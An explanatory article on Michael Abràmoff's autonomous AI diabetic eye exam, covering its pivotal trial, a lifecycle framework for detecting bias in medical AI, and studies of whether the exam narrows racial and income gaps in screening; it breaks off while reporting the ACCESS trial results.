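# Michael Abràmoff on bias, health equity and autonomous AI

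## Abràmoff, the diabetic eye exam and the first autonomous AI system

Michael Abràmoff is an ophthalmologist and computer engineer at the University of Iowa. He founded Digital Diagnostics, the company behind the first AI system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized to make a diagnosis without a doctor checking the result. The system looks for eye damage caused by diabetes. Abràmoff also writes about whether medical AI such as his will narrow or widen the gaps in health between groups of people.

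In *Considerations for addressing bias in artificial intelligence for health equity*, Abràmoff, Tarver and colleagues (2023) argue that AI may reduce unequal access to diagnosis and treatment or make disparities worse, depending on how its makers and users handle bias. Following the US Department of Health and Human Services, they define health equity as the absence of avoidable differences in health between social, demographic or geographic groups. They define bias broadly, as a differential impact of a healthcare process on a particular group. A process can therefore be biased even if its software reads every patient's retina equally well, for example because only clinics in rich suburbs bought it. A process without software is also biased if doctors treat one group worse than another. The article applies this idea to medical AI in general, but Abràmoff's experience comes mostly from the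 eye exam for people with diabetes.

### The disease and the missed exams

Diabetic eye disease has two main forms. Diabetic retinopathy damages blood vessels in the eye, as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) explains in *Treatments for Diabetes Eye Complications*. Diabetic macular edema is a swelling of the central retina, which people use to read and recognize faces. An estimated 9.60 million Americans had retinopathy in 2021, and 1.84 million of them had a form that threatened their sight, the American College of Physicians reported in *More than a quarter of diabetes patients have diabetic retinopathy, study estimates* (2023).

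Retinopathy causes no symptoms until its late stages, when vision loss can be sudden and permanent. *Mapping disparities in diabetic eye exam adherence using geographic information systems* (Dogra, Geiss and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate from 2005–2008 survey data that 73% of people with the disease did not know they had it. Treatment works best early, so someone has to examine the retina before the patient notices anything. *Eye Exam for Patients With Diabetes (EED)*, from the National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), gives the usual advice for type 2 diabetes: an exam at diagnosis, then one every year or two while the retina is clear and blood sugar is under control, and at least one a year after any retinopathy appears. An eye doctor can do this diabetic eye exam in person, or a trained reader can grade photographs of the retina.

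England has offered such exams nationally since 2003, with human graders reading the photographs. *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, an article in the trade journal Retinal Physician, reports that by 2009–10, for the first time in at least five decades, retinopathy was no longer the leading cause of certified blindness among working-age adults there. Diabetes care also improved in other ways over the same period, so the screening program may not be the only cause.

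The United States has no central program, and estimates of adherence (the share of people with diabetes who had their recommended exam in the period) range from about 15% to 66%. Most of that spread comes from differences in what researchers count. *Eye Care Utilization Among Insured People With Diabetes in the U.S., 2010–2014* (Benoit, Swenor and colleagues, 2019) followed the insurance claims of 298,383 people under 65 with type 2 diabetes and no diagnosed retinopathy. Only 15.3% had exams throughout the five years with no gap longer than two years, and 48.1% had no exam at all. *Disparities in Receipt of Eye Exams Among Medicare Part B Fee-for-Service Beneficiaries* (Lundeen, Wittenborn and colleagues, 2019) used a much easier standard, one exam in one year, and found that 54.1% of 8.3 million people with diabetes met it in 2017. The data came from traditional Medicare, the public insurance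 for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities.

The government's tracking figure for adults of all ages is higher. The Office of Disease Prevention and Health Promotion (ODPHP), in *Increase the proportion of adults with diabetes who have a yearly eye exam*, gives 66.0% for 2023 and 64.8% for 2019, and classes the difference as little or no change. A lower national figure, 58.3%, is from 2020, according to Retinal Physician's *Updates in the Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Landscape*, and is probably due to the pandemic. Niu, Burkemper and Jiang (2025), in *Trends in self-reported dilated eye examinations among diabetic adults in California*, found a similar fall in that state, from 70.0% in 2018–19 to 61.7% in 2020–21. The 15% figure therefore should not be taken as the share of Americans with diabetes who get an eye exam in a given year, although even the 66.0% figure leaves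 about a third without one.

The people who miss the exam are disproportionately poor, Black or Hispanic. In the Medicare data, 55.6% of white beneficiaries had an exam, compared with 48.9% of Black and 48.2% of Hispanic beneficiaries, though Medicare covers the exam for all of them. Dogra and colleagues mapped 15,656 patients of one university health system in Monroe County, New York. Overall, 31.5% were overdue, but the share ranged from 13% in the best ZIP code to 50% in the worst. A ZIP code's poverty rate and its share of residents without a high school diploma each accounted for half of that variation, and its share of Black residents accounted for nearly as much. Because these traits overlap heavily and the researchers tested them one at a time, the study cannot separate the effect of poverty from that of race. Rush, a comfortable and mostly white rural ZIP code, was an exception to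 the pattern, with one of the larger shares of overdue patients.

Distance may be the trouble in places like Rush. In a review of the research, Patel, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Social Determinants of Health and Impact on Screening, Prevalence, and Management*, list long journeys, poor housing, lack of insurance and the difficulty of getting an appointment on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. They add that only 20% of federally funded community health centers have an eye care professional on site. (Two of the reviewers, Roomasa Channa and Risa Wolf, have also published with Abràmoff.)

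Insurance clearly matters, since Retinal Physician reports yearly exam rates of 76% for insured Americans and 36% for uninsured ones. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because everyone in the claims study had continuous coverage and almost half still had no exam in five years. Most people with diabetes regularly see a primary care doctor, so that doctor's office is the obvious place for the exam, but few of these doctors can do it themselves. In a 2022 study that the journal describes, primary care doctors looked at the retina in 12% of patients and detected none of the disease present.

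A camera in the office avoids this problem, even without AI. Clinics can send the photographs to a human reader elsewhere, and when safety-net clinics in Kentucky did so, their average exam rate rose from 29.9% to 47.7% in a year. Software that reads the images on the spot gives an immediate result and removes the need for a human reader.

### How the autonomous exam works

Abràmoff's system, which his company first sold as IDx-DR, is an autonomous AI, meaning that it makes a medical decision without a clinician reviewing it. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the exam in detail.

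An existing member of the clinic's staff runs the system. In the trial, these operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. The operator takes two pictures of each retina, one centered on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and one on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. A first program checks within seconds whether the four images are in focus, properly exposed and aimed at the right area. If they are not, the operator tries again. After three failed attempts, the patient gets eye drops to widen the pupils, and the operator has three more tries. If those fail too, the system reports that the image quality is insufficient and gives no diagnosis.

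When the images pass, a second program looks for the lesions that doctors associate with retinopathy: microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels), hemorrhages, and exudates (fatty deposits). Each kind of lesion has its own detector. Another algorithm combines their findings into a single result: either the patient has more than mild disease, or the system did not detect it. Patients with a positive result need a referral to an eye specialist, while those with a negative result should come back in a year, in line with the American Academy of Ophthalmology's guidance for people with mild disease or none.

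Abràmoff and colleagues built the program to detect lesions partly to reduce bias. Retinopathy is more common in some racial groups than in others, but its signs are the same in all of them, and a doctor who sees several hemorrhages in a diabetic patient's retina will make the same diagnosis whatever the patient's ethnicity. A program that detects those signs should therefore be less prone to racial bias. The argument is sensible, but retinal pigment varies between people, so the same lesion can stand out more in one photograph than in another. Only a test on real patients could show whether the design reduced bias.

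### The 2018 pivotal trial

Between January and July 2017, ten US primary care practices enrolled 900 adults who had diabetes, no visual symptoms and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Their median age was 59; 28.6% were Black and 16.1% Hispanic. Each patient had the AI exam first. A certified photographer then took stereoscopic photographs, which covered more than twice as much of the retina as the AI exam's images, and a scan that measures retinal thickness. Three experienced readers at the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center graded the photographs by majority vote, without knowing the AI's results. The trial used their grading as the reference standard for judging the system. Patients counted as diseased if either eye had macular edema or more than mild retinopathy.

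Of the 892 patients who completed every part of the study, 819 had both a usable grading and a result from the AI. The main figures come from those 819 patients.

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of people with the disease whom the test flags | 87.2% (173 of 198 people) |
| Specificity | Share of people without the disease whom the test clears | 90.7% (556 of 621 people) |
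| Diagnosability | Share of people for whom the system can give a result at all | 96.1% (819 of 852 people) |

The first two percentages come from a statistical model and differ slightly from the raw counts, which give 87.4% and 89.5%. The specificity figures differ because investigators began seeking out patients with poorly controlled blood sugar partway through the trial to find enough cases of disease, and the model corrects for that. Diagnosability, which the article calls "imageability", excludes 40 patients who had no completed grading from Wisconsin.

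The system flagged 238 people, 65 of whom did not have the disease, and missed 25 who did, mostly less urgent cases. It caught 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease, including all 16 with the most advanced form of retinopathy. Abràmoff and colleagues point out that in earlier studies, ophthalmologists examining patients in person had sensitivities of only 33% to 73% against the same grading scale. But a nearly identical version of the system had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory set of images, which fell by about ten points when newly trained staff took the pictures and the reference standard became stricter.

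The article describes the sensitivity as exceeding a target of 85%. The estimate does exceed 85%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 81.8% to 91.2%. Formally, the trial had to reject the hypothesis that sensitivity was below 75%, and it did so comfortably. It would have done so even if the AI had been wrong about all 40 patients without a grading, which would have lowered the sensitivity to 80.7%.

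The system also checks only for diabetic eye disease. It did not flag 6 patients with a possible sign of glaucoma or 13 with changes that can indicate macular degeneration. An eye doctor would presumably have followed up with some of them.

The trial found no significant effect of race, ethnicity or sex on sensitivity or specificity. The only difference was higher specificity in people over 65. This supports the lesion-based design, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. With 25 missed cases across all the groups, the analysis could have detected only a large gap, and the article doesn't report sensitivity separately for Black, white or Hispanic patients.

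The patients left out of the analysis are more of a worry. Black patients made up 28.2% of those with complete results and 46.6% of the 73 without them. About 13% of Black patients had no usable result, against 6% of white patients. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race between the two sets, perhaps because their test covered all nine racial categories at once. A direct comparison of Black and white patients gives a gap that chance would seldom produce. The cause is unclear because the 73 include both the 40 patients with missing gradings, which were not the AI's fault, and 33 whose images the AI could not use, and the article does not split either group by race. Cataracts and other clouding of the lens were also far more common among the 73. Still, the trial does not rule out that the AI fails to diagnose one group more often, even if it is equally accurate for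 everyone it does diagnose.

### Authorization, payment and Abràmoff's stake

In February 2018, the FDA gave IDx-DR "breakthrough" status, which is meant for important new devices. In a statement published by the University of Iowa (2018) at the time, Abràmoff argued for the device on grounds of access: "Too many patients go blind needlessly because they aren't diagnosed in time." The FDA authorized it that April for adults 22 or older who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. IDx-DR was the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the agency had authorized in any field of medicine.

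National reimbursement began in 2021, with a billing code for eye exams read by AI. Without it, clinics would have had to pay for each exam another way, which is harder for clinics with poor patients. The company renamed the system LumineticsCore in March 2023. By then the FDA had cleared two competitors, EyeArt in 2020 and Aeye-DS in 2022.

Abràmoff treats patients at the University of Iowa's hospital and in the Iowa City veterans' health system, and public bodies such as the National Eye Institute have funded his research since 2004, according to the NCQA speaker page *Michael Abramoff, MD, PhD*. He holds a named chair in ophthalmology and a joint appointment in engineering, and his company, Digital Diagnostics, grew out of his university research, according to the American Medical Association (AMA) article *Using entrepreneurship, and AI, to expand access to care*. The company lists him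 as founder and executive chairman. He has declared ownership in it and patents related to his research, so he stands to gain if clinics and insurers accept that autonomous exams reduce disparities.

The same interest applies to the pivotal trial. IDx, as the company was then called, paid for it, and Abràmoff was its lead author. But the trial had real safeguards. An outside firm managed the data, and another locked the software before the first patient enrolled and kept the company from accessing it until the results were final. The FDA advised on the design and the statistical tests, as it commonly does when a company seeks authorization.

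FDA staff helped write the 2023 article on bias, along with authors from several other institutions. Digital Diagnostics (2023) noted in its press release that they came from the Center for Devices and Radiological Health, which regulates products like LumineticsCore. They know how a device moves from idea to market, and the article takes its basic structure from the FDA's own account of that process. Abràmoff, who founded Digital Diagnostics, therefore worked with employees of its regulator on how one might judge such products for fairness. The article sets no rules, and Abràmoff and colleagues offer it as the start of a discussion. It cites his system as an example of autonomous AI that won national coverage, but it is not an independent assessment of that system.

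## How bias enters at each stage of an AI system's life

Abràmoff's co-authors on the 2023 article included four FDA employees and Danton Char, who studies medical ethics at Stanford. Another co-author, Ziad Obermeyer of the University of California, Berkeley, led the study of racial bias that is the article's main example. Abràmoff and his colleagues wanted to show developers, regulators, insurers and clinicians where a medical AI system can begin to serve one group worse than another, how to measure the effect and what might reduce it.

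A 2020 paper by Char, Abràmoff and Chris Feudtner introduced the idea of following a system through its life, setting out the ethical questions that arise between its conception and its use in clinics. In *Foundational Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Utilizing Ophthalmic Images*, Abràmoff, Cunningham and colleagues (2021) then tried to attach measurements to those questions, which Abràmoff later called "metrics for ethics". They start from three principles of medical ethics: avoiding harm, respecting patients' autonomy, and equity. Ordinary sensitivity can serve as a metric for harm. For equity, the metric can be sensitivity for each racial group or population-achieved sensitivity, the share of all diseased people in a population whom a test identifies, counting those who never get the test as missed.

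These principles can conflict. An autonomous eye exam may reach more poor patients but do them little good if they cannot then get treatment. Abràmoff and colleagues also mention adjusting the system's output for patients who are already better off as a crude way to narrow a gap. This might improve equity but would probably harm those patients. Since no system can satisfy all three principles perfectly, they look for a Pareto optimum, a balance at which doing better on one principle means doing worse on another. Many such balances are possible, and they accept that ethical analysis alone cannot determine which is right.

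### Bias outside the model

Technical work on fairness often looks for bias inside the software. In their *FUTURE-AI* guidelines for medical imaging, Lekadir, Osuala and colleagues (2021) identify training data that lack diversity and balance as the main cause of algorithmic bias. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) divide the problem into bias in the model, variance in the training data and noise in those data. Abràmoff and colleagues object that this second approach assumes the reference standard is perfectly correct and leaves out what happens once a clinic starts using the system. A model could pass every such check and still leave one group with worse care.

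Their main example of this is a 2019 study by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, of commercial software that health systems used to pick out patients with complex needs for extra help. The software scored patients' risk by predicting how much their care would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But the US health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, because Black patients have less access to care. Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Correcting this would have raised Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

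The mistake was to choose cost as what the software should predict. It could predict costs well and still be badly biased, so comparing its predictions with actual costs would not have exposed the problem. *Putting equity first*, a 2026 article on postpartum depression, cites a test on what appears to be the same algorithm, in which the racial disparity fell by more than four-fifths when measures of clinical need replaced cost.

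The disagreement with more technical accounts is partly about emphasis. Lekadir and colleagues also warn that balanced data are not enough, and cite a mammography study in which automated support helped less skilled radiologists but made more skilled ones worse. Abràmoff and his co-authors add a systematic search for bias in the other stages, using the FDA's total product lifecycle, which divides a device's life into conception, design, development, validation, access and marketing, and monitoring.

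### From the choice of disease to the training data

Bias can enter at conception, when developers choose a disease. Nazer, Zatarah and colleagues (2023), in *Bias in artificial intelligence algorithms and recommendations for mitigation*, compare two inherited diseases. About 40,000 Americans have cystic fibrosis, which is more common in white people, and about 100,000 have sickle cell disease, which is more common in Black people. Yet the National Institutes of Health spends over three times as much per patient on cystic fibrosis. Developers who choose diseases by their funding will tend to build tools for the smaller group. Abràmoff and colleagues suggest considering diseases that burden underserved people most. The diabetic eye exam is a good choice by this standard, since poor, Black and Hispanic patients are more likely to miss it.

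Developers also choose a setting. If they build and test a system on people who see doctors regularly, and a health department then uses it to screen a whole community, it may perform much worse in practice than it did in testing. Comparing ordinary sensitivity with population-achieved sensitivity shows the difference, because ordinary sensitivity includes only people who took the test.

Local habits of care can mislead developers too. Abràmoff and colleagues use the term "vernacular medicine" for practice that suits the patients of a particular doctor or region. They cite research in which clinicians from different regions disagreed about the same patient in up to half of cases. This local fit may help a single doctor, who sees at most 30,000 to 40,000 patients in a career, but one AI system can examine hundreds of millions, many of whom the local habits don't suit. By 2023, Abràmoff was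 treating vernacular medicine simply as a source of bias. The proposed remedy is a development team with varied backgrounds, which might notice a local assumption before it becomes part of the software. This seems weak by itself, since people of varied backgrounds may still have trained in the same kind of hospital.

At the design stage, developers decide who will operate the system, how long an exam takes and how it fits into a clinic's day. An eye exam that needs a certified photographer or a second appointment will exclude the clinics and patients with the fewest resources. Abràmoff's company designed its system so that existing clinic staff could operate it after a few hours of training. Developers can measure how well these choices work by recording how much training operators need and how often they get a usable result.

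During development, bias can enter through the training data. Old medical records contain more about people with good access to care, and a large dataset does not solve this. Nazer and colleagues describe a model for predicting kidney injury that was developed with data on more than 700,000 US veterans. Over 90% were men and the average age was 62, so the model may be less reliable for young women. Collecting new data helps, but a study that takes up a working day will lose people who cannot afford to miss work. Abràmoff and colleagues call people missing from the data "invisible populations". Developers can compare their dataset with the intended patients, group by group, and recruit more people from underrepresented groups. They need an outside estimate of who the intended patients are, because they cannot tell from the dataset alone who is missing.

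The diagnoses attached to the data can also be biased. If doctors supply them, the system may learn the doctors' prejudices, and one study found that clinicians described Black patients more negatively in their charts. Doctors are also inconsistent. According to Abràmoff and colleagues, different clinicians disagree about the same patient in 30–50% of cases, and the same clinician gives a different diagnosis when seeing the same case again in 20–30%.

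They therefore rank reference standards in four levels. The lowest is a diagnosis by a single reader or a non-expert. The highest is the patient's actual outcome, or a grade given by an independent reading center on a scale that reliably predicts outcomes. Diabetic eye disease has such a scale, and the 2018 pivotal trial used it, so the ranking favors the kind of evidence that Abràmoff's company already had. The ranking is still sensible, but the top level is not always possible. A study to establish such a standard for retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of premature babies, might leave treatable infants untreated.

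Training a system on patient outcomes can also introduce bias. Suppose one group goes blind more often because its members get treatment later. A system trained with blindness as the outcome could then rate the same retinal damage as more dangerous in that group. Abràmoff and colleagues recognize this problem and recommend analyzing the training data by subgroup, which would reveal the difference but not its cause.

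### Trials, costs and follow-up

Validation can hide bias if the trial's clinics differ from those that will use the system. Clinics that serve disadvantaged patients may lack the trained operators that a trial site needs, so their patients may never enter the trial. Testing a system outside the normal workflow is also risky. Abràmoff and colleagues describe an AI aid for reading mammograms that the FDA had cleared after a study showed high accuracy. Fenton and colleagues found that, in practice, women whose radiologists used the aid had worse outcomes than women whose radiologists did not.

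The remedies are to recruit varied clinics, use ordinary staff, register the analysis in advance and compare results between groups. The 2018 trial did most of this, but it left out diagnosability by race, which validation should cover.

A system that passes its trial can still fail at the access stage because of its price. If rural or poor clinics cannot afford the device, or patients face a higher copayment, the exam will mostly reach people who already had access to one. Abràmoff and colleagues suggest returning to the design, perhaps to combine cheaper cameras with more sophisticated software. Even when the exam reaches patients, it prevents blindness only if those who test positive get treatment, and the poverty or distance that kept them from an eye exam can also keep them from an eye specialist. Population-achieved sensitivity does not capture this loss, because it counts a case as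 identified whether or not the patient is treated, so developers would also have to compare treatment rates between groups.

Monitoring means repeating these comparisons for as long as clinics use the system. Detecting a fall in sensitivity requires reference diagnoses for patients in ordinary clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues point out that obtaining one for every patient would bring back much of the cost and inconvenience that the AI exam avoids. Checking only a sample would be cheaper, but the sample might include too few diseased patients from a small minority group to reveal a problem.

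### Lesion detectors and race

In the 2023 article, Abràmoff and colleagues suggest that "racially invariant priors" may help prevent bias at the design stage. This is the article's most distinctive technical remedy, though they give it only one sentence. A prior here is knowledge that designers build into a system instead of leaving the system to learn it from data. In Abràmoff's system, the prior is the list of lesions to look for, which is the same for every race.

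A single network trained on whole photographs has no such constraint. It learns from images labeled with diagnoses and can use any pattern that separates diseased retinas from healthy ones. If most Black patients in the training data had severe disease, perhaps because they had gone years without an exam, the network could learn to treat a dark retina as a sign of disease. A system that first looks for lesions and then combines the findings has less opportunity to learn this shortcut. It is also easier to inspect, since engineers can test a hemorrhage detector separately on light and dark retinas. Abràmoff, whose company sells a lesion-based system, and his colleagues argue that bias is harder to anticipate, detect and correct in a "black box" whose workings nobody can analyze.

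The weak point is the assumption that an intermediate step removes information about race. In *Not Color Blind* (2021), Coyner, Singh and colleagues tested a similar assumption with 4,095 retinal photographs of 245 Black and white infants. Doctors had screened the infants for retinopathy of prematurity and found their blood vessels normal. One network turned each color photograph into a grayscale map of the vessels, which researchers had expected to remove differences in pigment. Other networks then learned to predict the infants' parent-reported race from the maps.

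When tested on 70 infants not included in their training, these networks scored 0.995 on the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, compared with 1.000 for the color photographs. The researchers then made every vessel equally bright and thinned each one to a line a single pixel wide. Performance fell as they removed more detail, but the networks still did better than chance. Predictions were accurate even from some maps that looked completely black to a human.

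Coyner and colleagues offer two explanations. The vessels may really differ between Black and white infants, or the first network may trace them differently when the retina is darker. If the second explanation is right, pigment could affect lesion detectors in the same way, and the final result would depend on pigment even though no part of the system uses race.

But the study does not show that any diagnostic system works this way. The researchers trained their networks specifically to predict race and did not compare diagnostic accuracy between the groups. Findings about a few types of lesion also contain much less information than a full map of the vessels. The study gives good reason to distrust any claim that a design is racially neutral because of how it works. Still, there is little evidence in it that lesion detectors are worse than a single network, and they may well be better.

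Later work has not settled the matter. *Fairness or Fallacy* (Mudassir, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI for detecting diabetic retinopathy underperforms for underrepresented or lower-income groups, but that statement is about such AI in general and does not compare designs. A better test would take patients of different races with equally severe disease and compare how often each design misses it. The 2018 trial tested only one design and had too few missed cases for this comparison.

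### Are the stages independent?

Abràmoff and colleagues write that the equity impact at each phase is "independent of all other phases". They later warn that biases introduced in design and development "will propagate to the other" if nobody corrects them before the next round of work. Taken literally, these statements conflict, because if a bias in the design carries over into development, the impact of development depends partly on the design.

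They make the first statement more reasonable by explaining that even if developers have removed all bias from the earlier stages, the next stage can introduce more. That is true, and compatible with bias spreading from one stage to another. But "independent" is a poor word for it, and could lead a company to audit each stage separately and miss problems that arise from two stages together. A detector's slightly lower accuracy on dark retinas, for example, might matter little with an expensive camera and a great deal with the cheap one that a poor clinic can afford.

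*Advancing health equity in proactive health management*, a 2026 article, takes nearly the opposite view. It describes bias as starting in the data and accumulating from there, which usually makes interventions at a single point ineffective. This seems too strong, since changing the target in the cost-prediction case apparently removed most of the disparity in who was selected. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, a systematic review from the same year, also concludes that strategies at different stages of the lifecycle can reduce bias. Whether one correction is enough probably depends on whether the bias has one main source.

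### How much bias is too much?

A more serious weakness is that the framework sets no thresholds for acceptable bias. Abràmoff and colleagues leave "stakeholders" to decide how much of a bias can and should be removed, given the benefits and burdens. A company could find that its system misses disease ten percentage points more often in one group than in another, decide that a remedy would cost too much, and still have followed the framework.

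Regulators set targets for overall accuracy. The 2018 trial had targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, according to Abràmoff and colleagues. One method they discuss for choosing these targets is to ask experts, but in a survey about a test for strep throat in children, 80% of pediatricians wanted a sensitivity of at least 95%, which no feasible test could reach. A limit on the gap between groups would be even harder to set, because it would have to cover access and treatment as well as accuracy.

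Abràmoff and his co-authors reply that they only mean to start a discussion and do not claim to cover every risk or remedy. Char, Abramoff and Feudtner, in *A Framework to Evaluate Ethical Considerations with ML-HCA Applications*, had already described a framework of this kind as "valuable, even necessary, but never comprehensive". (ML-HCA stands for machine learning healthcare applications.) Their reply is a fair answer to the complaint that the list of biases is incomplete. It is less convincing about thresholds, because a regulator could not tell from a longer list when to reject a device.

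Developers could set a fairness standard for each application, as a middle option between a universal limit and none at all. Lekadir and colleagues recommend that developers begin by defining what fairness requires in their application, how they will address likely biases and how they will measure success. If developers published those commitments before a trial, outsiders could at least hold them to their own standard.

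### Later use and criticism

In *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (2025), Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues adapted the lifecycle and its equity considerations for epidemiologists and data scientists. They want patients and community members to help develop an algorithm from the start, whereas the 2023 article's advice on diverse teams mentions engineers, data scientists and clinicians.

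They also separate two problems that Abràmoff's broad definition of bias combines. For them, bias means that an algorithm is less accurate for some groups, while unfairness can arise when the algorithm helps distribute something scarce. An algorithm that ranks patients for transplants could be equally accurate for all groups and still distribute organs unfairly. The distinction is useful for eye exams too, because a fair and accurate exam may send more patients to specialists who have few appointments.

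Their review also suggests that racial invariance will not work equally well everywhere. Doctors can define a retinal hemorrhage without reference to race, but a lung-function test compares a patient with an expected value, and someone has to decide which population's average to use for it. In a study of hypothetical cases, switching to race-neutral lung-function equations might have reduced surgeons' referrals of Black patients for lung cancer surgery from 79% to 53%. Removing race from the equations could deny some patients an operation, even though it helps others get an earlier diagnosis of lung disease.

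Other researchers also see a need to follow a system through its whole life. Nakayama, Matos and colleagues (2024), in *Unmasking biases and navigating pitfalls in the ophthalmic artificial intelligence lifecycle*, divide the lifecycle of eye-care AI into seven steps. *Application of frameworks for health technology implementation in primary and secondary care*, a 2026 review, criticizes existing frameworks for treating equity as an outcome and often relying on one-off evaluations. It calls for continuous monitoring with equity built in.

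There is still little research on the later stages. In *Integrating equity, diversity, and inclusion throughout the lifecycle of artificial intelligence*, Wang, Emami and colleagues (2025) reviewed studies published up to April 2022, before the framework appeared. Of the 20 empirical studies they found, only two considered equity in implementation. The more recent review by Mudassir and colleagues covers work up to 2026. Of its 23 studies of bias in disease detection, 15 were opinion or philosophical papers, and only three dealt mainly with bias in deployment.

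## Whether autonomous exams reach people who went without

Abràmoff argues for autonomous exams mainly on the grounds that they improve access. An ordinary diabetic eye exam usually requires a second appointment, a trip to another clinic and a wait. An autonomous exam avoids all three because it takes place during a visit the patient is already making. These obstacles are worst for people who can't easily leave work or pay for transport, who are disproportionately poor, Black or Hispanic. These patients should therefore gain the most from autonomous exams, and the gap in eye exam rates should narrow.

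*Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity* (Huang, Channa and colleagues, 2024) cites a focus group in which African American patients named transportation, lack of free time and inconvenience as their main reasons for missing exams. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) says that families of young people with diabetes report similar problems, along with confusion about whether the child needs an exam.

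Still, an exam in the doctor's office cannot reach people who never see a doctor. A camera with a remote human reader also saves patients the trip, as in the Kentucky clinics, so the AI's speed probably matters most after the exam, when a patient with a positive result decides whether to see a specialist.

### The Johns Hopkins clinics

Johns Hopkins Medicine, which has more than 30 primary care sites, began installing Abràmoff's AI system at some of them in 2020. Huang and colleagues, including Abràmoff, compared the clinics that had it by 2021 with those that never did. They included all adults with diabetes in Johns Hopkins primary care, 17,674 in 2019 and 17,590 in 2021. About 5,500 of them each year belonged to the AI clinics. Patients counted as adherent if they had an AI exam or a dilated exam by an ophthalmologist during the year.

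Adherence rose from 46.1% to 54.5% at the AI clinics and stayed at about 40% elsewhere. But the AI clinics served poorer patients. In 2019 the average household income was $63,400 at the AI clinics and $90,200 at the others, and patients of the AI clinics were twice as likely to live in the most deprived quarter of US neighborhoods. The researchers weighted the patients so that the groups were similar in age, race, insurance, income and other recorded traits. After weighting, adherence had risen by 7.6 percentage points more at the AI clinics than elsewhere (95% confidence interval 5.2 to 10.1).

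That is a large difference, and chance is an unlikely explanation. But nobody assigned the system to clinics at random, and weighting cannot correct for unrecorded differences, such as a manager determined to improve the exam rate. The AI clinics already had higher adherence in 2019 despite serving poorer patients, so they probably differed in some such way. The pandemic also fell between the two years, and some clinics may have recovered from it faster. With only one year of data from before the system arrived, the study cannot show whether the gap between the two sets of clinics was already growing.

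The mix of patients at the comparison clinics also changed. The total number of patients stayed nearly the same, but the number on Medicaid fell from 646 to 332 and the number from the most deprived neighborhoods fell from 2,396 to 1,376. Patients who left may have differed from those who stayed in ways that the weighting does not account for.

The definition of adherence leaves out exams by optometrists, who do many routine eye exams. If a patient had an AI exam instead of visiting an optometrist, the study would count it as a new exam even though the patient had not gone without one before.

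### Which patients gained

The study's summary gives an example of better health equity at the AI clinics, where the gap between Asian and Black patients shrank from 15.6 points to 3.5. The full results for those clinics are more mixed. The changes below come from a statistical model, so they differ slightly from simple subtraction.

| Patients at AI clinics | Number in 2019 | Adherence in 2019 | Adherence in 2021 | Change in points (95% confidence interval) |
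|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2,606 | 45.5% | 57.4% | +12.2 (9.7 to 14.7) |
| White | 2,411 | 45.7% | 51.0% | +5.8 (3.2 to 8.3) |
| Asian | 190 | 61.1% | 60.9% | +0.4 (−8.7 to 9.5) |
| Hispanic | 139 | 46.8% | 49.1% | +2.7 (−7.2 to 12.7) |
| Non-English-speaking | 112 | 45.5% | 47.7% | +2.8 (−9.1 to 14.7) |
| On Medicaid | 295 | 30.2% | 43.8% | +13.7 (6.7 to 20.7) |
| Most deprived neighborhoods | 2,172 | 45.3% | 54.9% | +9.9 (7.2 to 12.6) |
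| Least deprived neighborhoods | 417 | 53.7% | 53.7% | +0.5 (−5.4 to 6.5) |

Black patients gained about twice as much as white patients, while at the clinics without AI their adherence fell by 0.6 points. This fits the access argument well. It is odd evidence of a disparity removed, though, because in 2019 Black and white patients at the AI clinics had almost the same adherence. By 2021 Black patients were 6.4 points ahead. Few people would object to that, since Black patients with type 2 diabetes are more likely to develop retinopathy. But to find a racial gap that closed, Huang and colleagues had to compare Black patients with a group of 190 Asian patients. (The gap did at least close in the right way, through a rise among Black patients.)

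They also highlight a 19-point rise among Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients, but that is a change from 4 of 15 patients in 2019 to 6 of 13 in 2021, too few to draw a conclusion from.

The results by poverty are better evidence for the equity claim. Adherence among patients from the most deprived neighborhoods was initially 8.4 points lower than among those from the least deprived, but ended about a point higher, and the most deprived group was large. Medicaid patients also made one of the biggest gains, although in 2021 they still had the lowest adherence of any insurance group at these clinics.

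The study doesn't establish whether Hispanic patients and those who preferred a language other than English gained from autonomous exams. Their estimated gains were small, but the intervals are wide enough to include both a decline and a gain as large as that of Black patients. Huang and colleagues suggest that distrust of AI might explain why some groups gained little, but with so few patients, the differences between groups may be due to chance.

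The study also could not test the argument in places where patients travel farthest, because about 99.8% of its patients lived in metropolitan areas. Huang and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to small towns and rural areas.

### The ACCESS trial

A randomized trial avoids the problem of clinics that differ from the start. Wolf and colleagues, again including Abràmoff, ran one called ACCESS at two sites of the Johns Hopkins pediatric diabetes center in Baltimore. They enrolled 164 people aged 8 to 21 who were due for an eye exam and had not had one in the past six months. About 35% were Black and 47% were on Medicaid. Half had an autonomous exam on the spot, without eye drops. The other half were referred to an optometrist or ophthalmologist, with a scripted explanation of why the exam mattered and a handout on how to get one.

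All 81 people in the AI group completed an exam. In the comparison group, where people received a careful referral, 18 of 82 (22%) completed one within six months. The researchers had expected about 60%.

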